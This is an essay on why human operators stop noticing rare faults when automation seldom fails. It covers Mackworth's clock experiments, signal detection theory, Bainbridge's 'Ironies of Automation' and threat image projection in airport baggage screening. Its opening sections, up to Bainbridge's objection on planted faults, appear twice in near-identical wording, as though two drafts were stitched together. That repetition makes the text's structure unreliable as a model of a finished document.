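# Keeping operators attentive when automation rarely needs them: contrived tasks and meaningful work

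## Why people stop noticing when automation rarely fails

Watch-keeping means looking or listening for a rare signal over a long period and acting when it comes. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers did this on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for the blips that marked German U-boats. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to care, since any U-boat they missed was free to attack Allied shipping. Yet they missed more and more blips as a flight went on, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

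Machines have since taken over much of the detecting and steering that people did by eye and hand. In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine does the continuous task while a person, the operator, sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when it fails. Pilots do this with an autopilot, and technicians do it in power station control rooms. The better the machine works, the less there is for the operator to notice. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists some of the consequences, including the slow response to a 2012 break-in at a storage site for enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Three protesters set off alarms in the system that guards were watching, but more than two hours passed before anyone detected the breach.

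Designers can try to make an operator more attentive by adding contrived tasks or by giving the operator meaningful work. A contrived task exists only to hold, test or train attention, and the process does not use its result. One example is a button that a train driver must press at intervals. Another is a planted signal, an artificial target or fault placed among the real ones, such as the fictitious weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of airline baggage. Meaningful work produces a result that the process, or a later decision about it, does use. The operator might steer by hand for a while or diagnose a fault together with the machine. Some tasks are hard to classify. A pilot who flies by hand for ten minutes is controlling the aeroplane, though the autopilot could have done it and the airline may want the exercise only for practice. To choose well, a designer needs some idea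 of why people fail at keeping watch, which psychologists have debated since the 1940s.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar observers were missing submarines. He built a laboratory imitation of the job. For two hours, his subjects watched a blank clock face on which a black pointer jumped 0.3 inch every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inch, and they had to press a key. These double jumps came about 12 times in each half-hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, or about one jump in 150. The prevalence of signals, the share of inspected moments that contain a real one, was therefore below 1 per cent.

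Detections fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly to the end of the session. Researchers have found this vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch goes on, with many other displays and with sounds. Most of the decline happens within the first half-hour, although people often remember the result as a rule that anyone can watch for half an hour and then fails. A 1974 review cited by See found that the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

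Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. A telephone call in the middle of the watch reduced or removed it, as did a half-hour break or telling subjects how they were doing. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, points out that urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real jobs. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decrement by giving people an artificial watch task in which they have no stake. In Mackworth's set-up and most that followed, nothing the watcher does affects what appears next, whereas in many jobs it does. Field results are mixed. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues added simulated aircraft tracks to the live air picture that North American air-defence operators were monitoring. See reports that they found no overall effect of time on watch,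 but did find a decrement on the midnight shift. In another study she describes, 42 working surveillance-camera operators watched 90 minutes of realistic video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent of them lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60 per cent in the second. So the laboratory effect does occur at work, but less uniformly than the classic curve suggests, and it depends a good deal on shift and display.

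### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher who presses no key may have seen nothing, or may have seen something and thought it too doubtful to report. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, distinguishes these cases using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of real signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless events that he reports as signals.

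Sensitivity is how well he can tell a signal from a harmless event:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is how much evidence he demands before he reports one:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is positive for a cautious watcher and negative for one who reports readily.

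Suppose someone catches 85 per cent of signals early in a watch and 74 per cent an hour later. Three different changes could each explain this drop. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the formulas.

| State of the watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 2.0% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 74% | 0.7% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
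| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 74% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Unchanged when attending, but absent 13% of the time | 74% | 1.7% | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The bottom row shows a problem that *The vigilance decrement* raises. Someone who has looked away or started to daydream produces neither hits nor false alarms, which the formulas make look like both lower sensitivity and greater caution.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause from the start. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had concluded that the criterion almost always changed but sensitivity often did not. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Opinion has since moved partly back toward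 the criterion explanation. False alarms are so rare in many of these experiments that estimates of sensitivity (d′) are unreliable, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which only a stricter criterion and lapses of attention reliably accounted for the decline.

The dispute has practical consequences because a watcher's criterion for reporting a signal depends partly on how often he expects one. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of signals between 2 and 36 per cent in 1969, hits and false alarms both rose with it. Planted signals might therefore loosen the criterion of an operator who has grown too cautious, while also increasing false alarms. They don't make a faint signal clearer, which requires a better display. If the operator's mind has wandered, the designer has to bring it back, and how to do that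 depends on why it wandered.

### Exhausted, bored or drawn elsewhere

One theory is that watching is hard mental work. The observer has to compare each event with a standard repeatedly, which uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain restores it. In 2014, See judged that this resource theory had the broadest support. Consistent with the theory, observers rate the workload of vigilance tasks higher than that of mental arithmetic on a standard NASA questionnaire, and their stress hormones rise during a watch. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, self-reported fatigue rose by 120 per cent over a 40-minute vigil. Performance also tends to decline faster when targets are harder to distinguish from other events, and sleep loss makes the decline worse.

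Other psychologists see the opposite problem. They think so little happens that the observer gets bored, performs the task mindlessly and starts thinking about unrelated things, which is called mind wandering. Hemmerich and colleagues list the evidence: people report more off-task thoughts as a session proceeds, they sometimes do worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and they improve when experimenters make the task more varied or engaging.

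Newer theories do not attribute the decline in attention to a mental resource running out. On the resource-control account, people have the same capacity at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but their minds wander by default, and the control that prevents this weakens over time. On the opportunity-cost account, people constantly compare, mostly without knowing it, the value of staying on the task with the value of attending to something else. When nothing happens on a display, they become more and more likely to turn their attention elsewhere. Rewards do improve performance, but only briefly. Hemmerich and colleagues also mention a study of mammogram reading, where a miss may be fatal, in which sensitivity did not decline over time.

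These accounts lead to different advice for designers about adding a task. If watching exhausts people, an extra task should make them worse because it uses the same limited mental resources, and the right remedies are rest, shorter watches and clearer signals. If watching leaves people with too little to do, an extra task may help by keeping them awake and occupied. If people attend to whatever seems most worthwhile, an extra task could help or hurt. It helps when doing it well requires looking at the process. When it is more interesting than the process and located away from it, it becomes a distraction, and the better remedy is to make the watch itself more worthwhile by giving the operator some control or some visible result.

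Experiments with heavier loads have produced mixed results. In 1963, Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, and the decrement began with the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decrement, though their subjects missed many signals throughout. Loeb and others found that extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level. A more recent study found a marked decrement under both low and high load but none in between, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

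None of the theories explains all of this. The, idea that attention runs down with use doesn't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call helped, since a call is hardly a rest, and the stress hormones are hard to explain if watching is merely dull. But the typical operator of a system that hardly ever fails probably has too little to do for most of the shift, then suddenly too much when something breaks. Added work might therefore help, provided that it is light, easy to drop, and close to what the operator is supposed to be watching.

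### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined how operators end up with monitoring jobs, a question the vigilance experiments did not address. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

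She argued from Mackworth's result that if even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it. This overstates the evidence. Mackworth's subjects got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them, and the air-defence operators mostly maintained their performance outside the midnight shift. Her conclusion is still a prudent rule for designers, because a plant cannot rely on a person who catches only most faults.

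Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. She accepted that a designer might need "alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses the operator. Alarms can also go unheeded. See writes that at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, nursing staff tuned out various alarms for 20 minutes while a patient's heart rate fell and finally stopped.

Managers had an older method of forcing attention, the compulsory log, in which the operator writes down instrument readings at set times. Bainbridge dismissed it because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The log proves that the operator was at the panel, but the operator may not have considered whether any reading was strange. The same doubt applies to any contrived task that people can perform by habit.

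Her deeper objection is that the operator has no clear basis for judging the computer's decisions. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time, and so can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. But if human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is also a doubtful basis for that check. Staying alert does not solve this problem, because the operator also needs to know what the machine is doing and what it ought to be doing, and its failures need to be obvious. Automatic control often compensates for a developing fault, which hides the trend until the system can no longer cope. Donald Norman later made a similar argument, that automation gives too little feedback.

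Taking over is even harder. Someone who has not controlled a process for months is out of the loop, meaning they no longer take part in control and are therefore slow to detect, understand or correct a failure. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. In manual plants, they used to come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

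To counter the loss of skill, she suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift. Experimenters later tried this idea in flight simulators by handing control back at intervals. If the suggestion seemed laughable for a particular plant, she wrote, the company had to provide simulator practice. Operators may want manual control anyway. She knew of one automated plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

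People often propose solving the vigilance problem by artificially raising the signal rate. Bainbridge thought that making the computer fail more often was the wrong way to do this, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

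I think her objection is sound for the case she had in mind and narrower than it first appears.

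## Why people stop noticing when automation rarely fails

Watch-keeping means looking or listening for a rare signal over a long period and acting when it comes. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers did this on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for the blips that marked German U-boats. They were thoroughly trained and had every reason to care, since a U-boat they missed was free to attack Allied shipping. Even so, they missed more and more blips as a flight went on, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

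Machines now do much of the detecting and steering that people once did by eye and hand, while people watch the machines. Engineers call this supervisory control. The machine does the continuous task, and a person, the operator, sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when it fails. Pilots do this with autopilots, and technicians do it in power station control rooms. A better machine gives the operator less to see. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists some of the consequences. In 2012, three protesters broke into a storage site for enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set off alarms in the system that guards were watching. More than two hours passed before anyone detected the breach.

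Designers who want a more attentive operator can add a contrived task or give the operator meaningful work. A contrived task exists only to hold, test or train attention, and the process does not use its result. One example is a button that a train driver must press at intervals. Another is the planted signal, an artificial target or fault among the real ones, such as the fictitious weapons that software inserts into X-ray images of airline baggage. Meaningful work, such as steering by hand for a while or diagnosing a fault together with the machine, produces a result that is used in the process or in a later decision about it. Some tasks fall between the two. A pilot who flies by hand for ten minutes is controlling the aeroplane, but the autopilot could have done it and the airline may want the exercise only for practice. To choose well, designers need some idea of why operators stop noticing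 problems, which psychologists have debated for decades.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar observers were missing submarines. He imitated the job in a laboratory. For two hours, subjects watched a black pointer on a blank clock face jump 0.3 inch every second, and had to press a key when it jumped 0.6 inch instead. There were about 12 of these double jumps in each half-hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, or about one in every 150 jumps. The prevalence of signals, meaning the share of inspected moments that contain a real one, was therefore below 1 per cent.

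Detections fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly to the end of the session. Researchers have found this vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals over time, with many other displays and with sounds. Most of the decline usually happens within the first half-hour, although people often remember the result as a rule that anyone can watch for half an hour and then fails. In a 1974 review cited by See, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

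Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. He reduced or removed it with a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on how subjects were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University.

The decrement seen in the laboratory also occurs at work, though less uniformly than the classic curve suggests. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) discusses an objection from the psychologist Peter Hancock, who argues that experimenters create the decrement themselves by imposing an artificial vigil. In Mackworth's set-up, and in most that followed, nothing the watcher does affects what appears next, which is untrue of many jobs. See describes two field studies. In 1995 Pigeau and colleagues inserted simulated aircraft tracks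 into the live air picture that North American air-defence operators were monitoring. They found no overall effect of time on watch, but they did find a decrement on the midnight shift. In the other study, 42 working surveillance-camera operators watched 90 minutes of realistic video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 per cent of them lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60 per cent in the second.

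### Failing to see and declining to report

A watcher who doesn't press a key may have seen nothing, or may have seen something but been too unsure to report it. Vigilance researchers began using signal detection theory in the early 1960s to distinguish these cases. The theory uses the hit rate H, which is the share of real signals the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless events the watcher reports as signals.

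Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a signal from a harmless event:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting one:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is positive for a watcher who is cautious about reporting and negative for one who reports readily.

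Suppose someone catches 85 per cent of signals early in a watch and 74 per cent an hour later. Three quite different changes could explain this drop.

| State of the watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 2.0% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 74% | 0.7% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Lower sensitivity, same criterion | 74% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
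| Unchanged when attending, but absent 13% of the time | 74% | 1.7% | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The bottom row is a problem because someone who has looked away or started to daydream produces neither hits nor false alarms, which in the formulas looks like a mixture of worse sensitivity and greater caution.

*The vigilance decrement* recounts that researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline from the start. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory blamed a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor blamed a loss of sensitivity. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had concluded that the criterion almost always changed but sensitivity often did not. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Opinion has since moved partly back toward the criterion explanation. Many of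 these experiments produce so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity (d′) are unreliable, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which only caution and lapses of attention reliably accounted for the decline.

The dispute matters in practice because a watcher's criterion depends partly on what the watcher expects. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of signals between 2 and 36 per cent in 1969, hits and false alarms both rose as the share increased. Planted signals might therefore loosen the criterion of an operator who has grown too cautious, but they would also lead to more false alarms. They don't make a faint signal clearer, and the designer needs a better display for that. If the operator's mind has wandered, the way to bring it back depends on why it wandered.

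### Exhausted, bored or drawn elsewhere

One explanation, resource theory, is that watching is hard mental work. The observer has to judge event after event, which uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain restores it. In 2014, See judged that this theory had the broadest support. The strain on observers is consistent with it. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they generally rate the workload of vigilance tasks higher than that of mental arithmetic, and their stress hormones rise during a watch. In one experiment, self-reported fatigue rose by 120 per cent over 40 minutes. Performance also tends to decline more steeply when targets are harder to distinguish, and sleep loss makes it worse.

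Other psychologists see the opposite problem. So little happens that the observer gets bored, performs the task mindlessly and starts mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task. Hemmerich and colleagues list the evidence: people report more off-task thoughts as a session proceeds, they sometimes do worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and they improve when experimenters make the monitoring task more varied or engaging.

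Newer theories do not assume that a mental resource runs out. According to the resource-control account, people have the same capacity at the end of a watch as at the beginning, but mind wandering is the mind's default state and the control that prevents it weakens over time. According to the opportunity-cost account, people constantly compare, mostly unconsciously, the value of staying on the task with the value of attending to something else. When nothing happens on a display, they become increasingly likely to favor something else. Rewards improve performance, but only briefly. Hemmerich and colleagues also mention a study of mammogram reading, where the stakes are far higher than in a laboratory, in which sensitivity did not decline over time.

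These accounts have different implications for whether a designer should add a task. If watching exhausts people, an extra task should tire them further and worsen their performance, so the right remedies are rest, shorter watches and clearer signals. If watching leaves people with too little to do, an extra task may help by keeping them awake and occupied. If people attend to whatever seems most worthwhile, an extra task helps when doing it well requires looking at the process, but distracts them when it is more interesting than the process and elsewhere on the desk. On this account, the better remedy is to make the watch itself worth attending to, by giving the operator some control or some visible result.

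Experiments with heavier loads, several of which appear in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, have had mixed results. In 1963, Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once, and the decrement began with the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours and found little or no decrement. Their subjects were far from perfect throughout, however, and steady performance can still be poor. Loeb and his co-workers found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low point. A more recent study found a marked decrement under both low and high load and none in between, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

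None of the theories explains all of these findings. The idea that watching drains a limited supply of attention doesn't easily explain why Mackworth's telephone call helped, since a call is hardly a rest. Nor does boredom alone easily explain the stress hormones. But the typical operator of a system that rarely fails probably has too little to do for most of the shift, then suddenly too much when something breaks. Added work might therefore help, provided it is light, easy to drop, and close to what the operator has to watch.

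### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked why people have monitoring jobs at all, a question the vigilance experiments don't address. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable still leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

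Her conclusion about monitoring overstates Mackworth's result. She argued that if even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, then it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults, and an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it. But Mackworth's subjects could still detect signals, though they got worse at it, and the air-defence operators mostly maintained their performance outside the midnight shift. Her conclusion is still a prudent rule for designers, because a dangerous plant cannot rely on a watcher who misses some faults.

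Alarm systems can also fail, and someone has to notice when they do. Bainbridge accepted that a designer might need "alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses the operator. People can also ignore alarms that sound. At Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, See writes, nursing staff tuned out various alarms for 20 minutes while a patient's heart slowed and finally stopped.

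An older way for managers to force attention was to require operators to log instrument readings. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A full log proves that the operator was at the panel, but not that they would have recognized an abnormal reading. The same doubt applies to any contrived task that people can perform by habit.

Her deeper objection is that the operator cannot properly check the computer's decisions. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator cannot follow those decisions in real time, and so can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator can accept or reject them. Being more alert would not solve this, because the operator needs to know what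 the machine is doing and what it ought to be doing, and needs its failures to be obvious. Automatic control often hides failures by compensating for a developing fault, so the operator does not see the trend until the fault is beyond control. Donald Norman later made a similar argument, that automation gives too little feedback.

Taking over is even harder. An operator who has not controlled a process for months is out of the loop, meaning that they no longer take part in control and are therefore slow to detect, understand or correct a failure. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. Operators also need time to learn the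 current state of the process. In manual plants, they might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

Her remedy for lost skill was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Later flight-simulator experiments used a related idea, returning control to the pilot at intervals. If manual control was a laughable suggestion for a particular plant, she wrote, then the operators had to have simulator practice. Some operators want manual control anyway. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

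People often propose solving the vigilance problem by raising the signal rate artificially. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

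The objection is sound for the case she had in mind, but it applies less widely than it first appears to. A fictitious weapon in a suitcase gives the screener no evidence about whether the X-ray machine works. Some loss of trust can also be useful. Operators can become complacent, checking an automatic system less than its real chance of failure warrants, and a few planted faults might correct that. But planting faults too often makes the system look much less reliable than it is. If a controller really fails once in 100,000 decisions and its owners plant a fault in every thousandth, the operator sees a machine that fails about a hundred times as often as the real one, and may reasonably start doing its work by hand.

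### What an added task is for, and how to judge it

People who propose contrived tasks tend to fail to distinguish four purposes: making the operator more alert, raising the operator's expectation of a signal, measuring performance, and training. A task that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

Low arousal is the easiest cause to address. Mackworth's telephone call worked even though it had nothing to do with the clock. Almost any interruption might work, at least until people learn to deal with it half asleep. But an operator who is awake may still be looking at the wrong thing.

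Planted signals must resemble real ones to raise operators' expectation of a real signal, so that operators look for both at once. The effect can last after the planting stops. In several experiments that *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites, people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in the later test.

Pigeau and colleagues put simulated tracks on air-defence screens to measure operators' hit rate reliably under working conditions, so the tracks had to look exactly like genuine ones. A measurement programme like this can succeed without improving anyone's attention, for example by showing managers that the midnight shift needs changing.

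Training requires practice and, above all, feedback. In 1981, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detection had become automatic, and found that performance on the practised task did not decline over time. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare failures, but cautioned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses to particular faults.

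When planted signals make operators expect signals more often, they also raise the hit rate. If a manager uses the same signals to measure performance, the measured hit rate will be higher than the operators would achieve if the planting stopped.

A remedy should therefore be judged by whether it improves detection and handling of real rare events, not only performance on the added task, such as a driver's button presses. Researchers can seldom test this directly because the events are rare. To show with ordinary statistical confidence that a remedy raises detection from 80 to 90 per cent, they would need about 200 real events with the remedy and another 200 without it, and few industries have that many. They use simulators and planted signals instead, and the value of the results depends on how closely these resemble a real failure in appearance, rarity and surprise. Handling needs a separate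 test, because an operator can spot a fault at once and then destabilise the plant while responding to it.

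## Fictitious threats in airport baggage screening

Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for weapons but almost never see a real bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. Software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals the answer. The aviation industry calls this threat image projection, and regulators in many countries require it. It is more likely to work than most contrived tasks because the added task, finding a weapon in a bag, is the same as the real one. Researchers can also check it against covert tests, which are close to the real event because people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint and the airport records whether the screener finds them.

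### From stored picture to score

The software picks a picture at random from a library and places it at a random position in the image of a real bag. Airports usually do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a European airport that did it to 2.9 per cent, using two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each. Roughly 60 per cent of the pictures showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four pictures, from different angles.

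Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that when the software merges the two images, it must give the weapon a believable colour and brightness, which depend on the material and density of both the weapon and whatever overlaps it. The software must also process both images identically, for example by sharpening their edges to the same degree.

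The screener then decides whether the bag needs a closer look. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the messages that follow. If the screener reports the planted weapon, a message confirms the hit, and the screener inspects the bag again without it, since the bag could still contain a real threat. If the screener does not report it within a set time, a message reveals the miss. If the screener reports a threat but the software has planted nothing, a message indicates this, and staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.

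The system records every hit and miss, and airports typically work out each screener's hit rate every six months. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a threshold must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Airports can control fictitious threats more closely in hold baggage screening than in cabin baggage screening. Hold baggage screeners often sit away from the bags and cannot compare a suitcase with its picture, so the software can show them a complete, prepared image of a bag that is not there. Staff can discard unrealistic images beforehand. They can also include prepared images of harmless bags, which lets them measure the false-alarm rate properly. This is harder with cabin bags, because an alarm on a bag with no fictitious threat may be a mistake or may be a response to a real prohibited item, often just a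 large bottle of liquid.

The idea is much older than the software. In 1964 R. T. Wilkinson published a paper in *Ergonomics* on artificial signals as an aid to inspection. A year earlier, Broadbent and Gregory had attributed the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Adding artificial signals fits that explanation, since it should keep watchers expecting signals. Experimenters who tried it in laboratory vigils often found that people detected more.

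Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures destroy trust mostly doesn't apply here, because a planted pistol changes what the screener inspects without making the machine fail. The screener also learns within seconds that it was a plant. When an engineer makes an autopilot fail, by contrast, the pilot sees evidence that the autopilot is unreliable and has to recover a real aeroplane. Some scanners mark suspicious areas automatically, which makes the two cases more alike. A planted bomb without a mark then looks like a failure of the detector, and a screener who sees many of these may trust the detector less than they should. Planting errors for people who review the work of AI agents carries the same risk.

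### Rare targets and missed targets

People tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Godwin (2008), in *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, studied the effect in untrained people and then found it in airport screeners too, so professional experience does not remove it. He suggested showing screeners more dummy items.

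*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports an experiment in which 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour on two occasions, three to five weeks apart. In one session, one image in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other, half did. When threats were common, the screeners found more of them and raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a looser criterion for calling an image a threat.

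The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the effect still took time to develop. Between the first 20 minutes and the next 20, false alarms rose in the session with many threats and fell in the session with few. Screeners apparently had to experience the rate before they fully adjusted to it. This favors planting signals over warning people, and it fits Mackworth's failure to improve detection by urging his subjects to pay attention. However, even the lower threat rate in this experiment was far above the rate at a real checkpoint.

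Gelernter's *Effective threat detection for surveillance* (2013) used much rarer events in a simulated surveillance study to test whether repeating a rare event makes people more likely to report it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013), 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched two hours of video from inside buildings, with ten camera views alternating across the four quarters of a monitor. They spent most of their time counting and classifying the hats that people in the videos wore, but had to summon the police with a mouse click if they saw a threat. The video contained two threats for one group of 36, nine for another and 25 for the third.

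People who saw two threats failed to detect them correctly about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who saw 25 threats. Most of the threats they missed were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The 45 per cent figure is rough because 36 people saw two threats each, which gives only 72 chances at detection and a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. People who saw 25 threats also had more practice at recognising them. Since every threat in the experiment counted as real, Gelernter showed only that frequent events are easier to catch, not that planted events help people catch different, genuine ones.

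The hat-counting probably made matters worse. People who concentrate on one thing often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, found that 66 per cent of people in a security-monitoring task missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching. Experienced operators did no better than novices. 55 per cent missed the unexpected event when it was relevant to the task, and 79 per cent when it was irrelevant. So a planted signal should probably be something the watcher already has reason to look for.

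The rarity of a particular item matters as well as the rarity of threats in general. The psychologists Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for prohibited items. Players were most likely to miss the rarest items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This could limit the benefit of projection. A screener who sees a planted pistol every day may come to expect pistols, while a new design of bomb absent from the library stays as rare and unexpected as before.

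### What a higher rate does to the criterion

A calculation shows how large the effect of prevalence could be. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements of real screeners. Take an ideal observer with a sensitivity of d′ = 3 who wants to make as few errors as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the prevalence of targets, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

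and the resulting hit and false-alarm rates are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion.

| Prevalence of targets | Criterion c | Targets detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 6% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.30 | 58% | 0.3% |

The observer can see equally well in both rows, and only the criterion has changed. When targets are extremely rare, almost any suspicious shape is more likely to be a harmless object, such as a hairdryer, than a gun, so an observer who wants few errors lets nearly everything through.

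Suppose that a million bags contain 100 real threats, and that the airport plants weapons in one of every 50 bags. The observer treats planted and real weapons alike and finds about 58 of the 100 real threats, instead of the 6 they would find without planting. False alarms rise from two or three to about 2,500. By the observer's own standard, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, planting makes the results much worse, because it prevents 52 misses but adds about 2,500 false alarms. Planting is justified only because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a suitcase needlessly. With one planted weapon in 50 bags, the observer behaves as though a miss were about 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

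Real screeners gain less than this. The formulas assume that the evidence for a threat varies as much among bags with weapons as among harmless bags, but Buser's experiment contradicts that. When the screeners changed their criterion, z(H) moved only about 0.65 times as far as z(F), so each increase in false alarms produced fewer extra hits than the formulas predict. If we keep the table's two false-alarm rates and the 58 per cent detection rate at the higher prevalence, a slope of 0.65 gives a detection rate of about 17 per cent at the lower prevalence instead of 6. The improvement is then still large, at 41 percentage points instead of 52.

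### Whether screeners can tell the difference

The whole benefit depends on screeners being unable to tell planted weapons from real ones. If every planted weapon had a faint halo around it, the observer in the example would report every halo and go on treating all other bags as though one in 10,000 contained a threat. Their score on planted images would approach 100 per cent, but they would still detect only 6 per cent of real threats. A manager who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the programme was highly successful.

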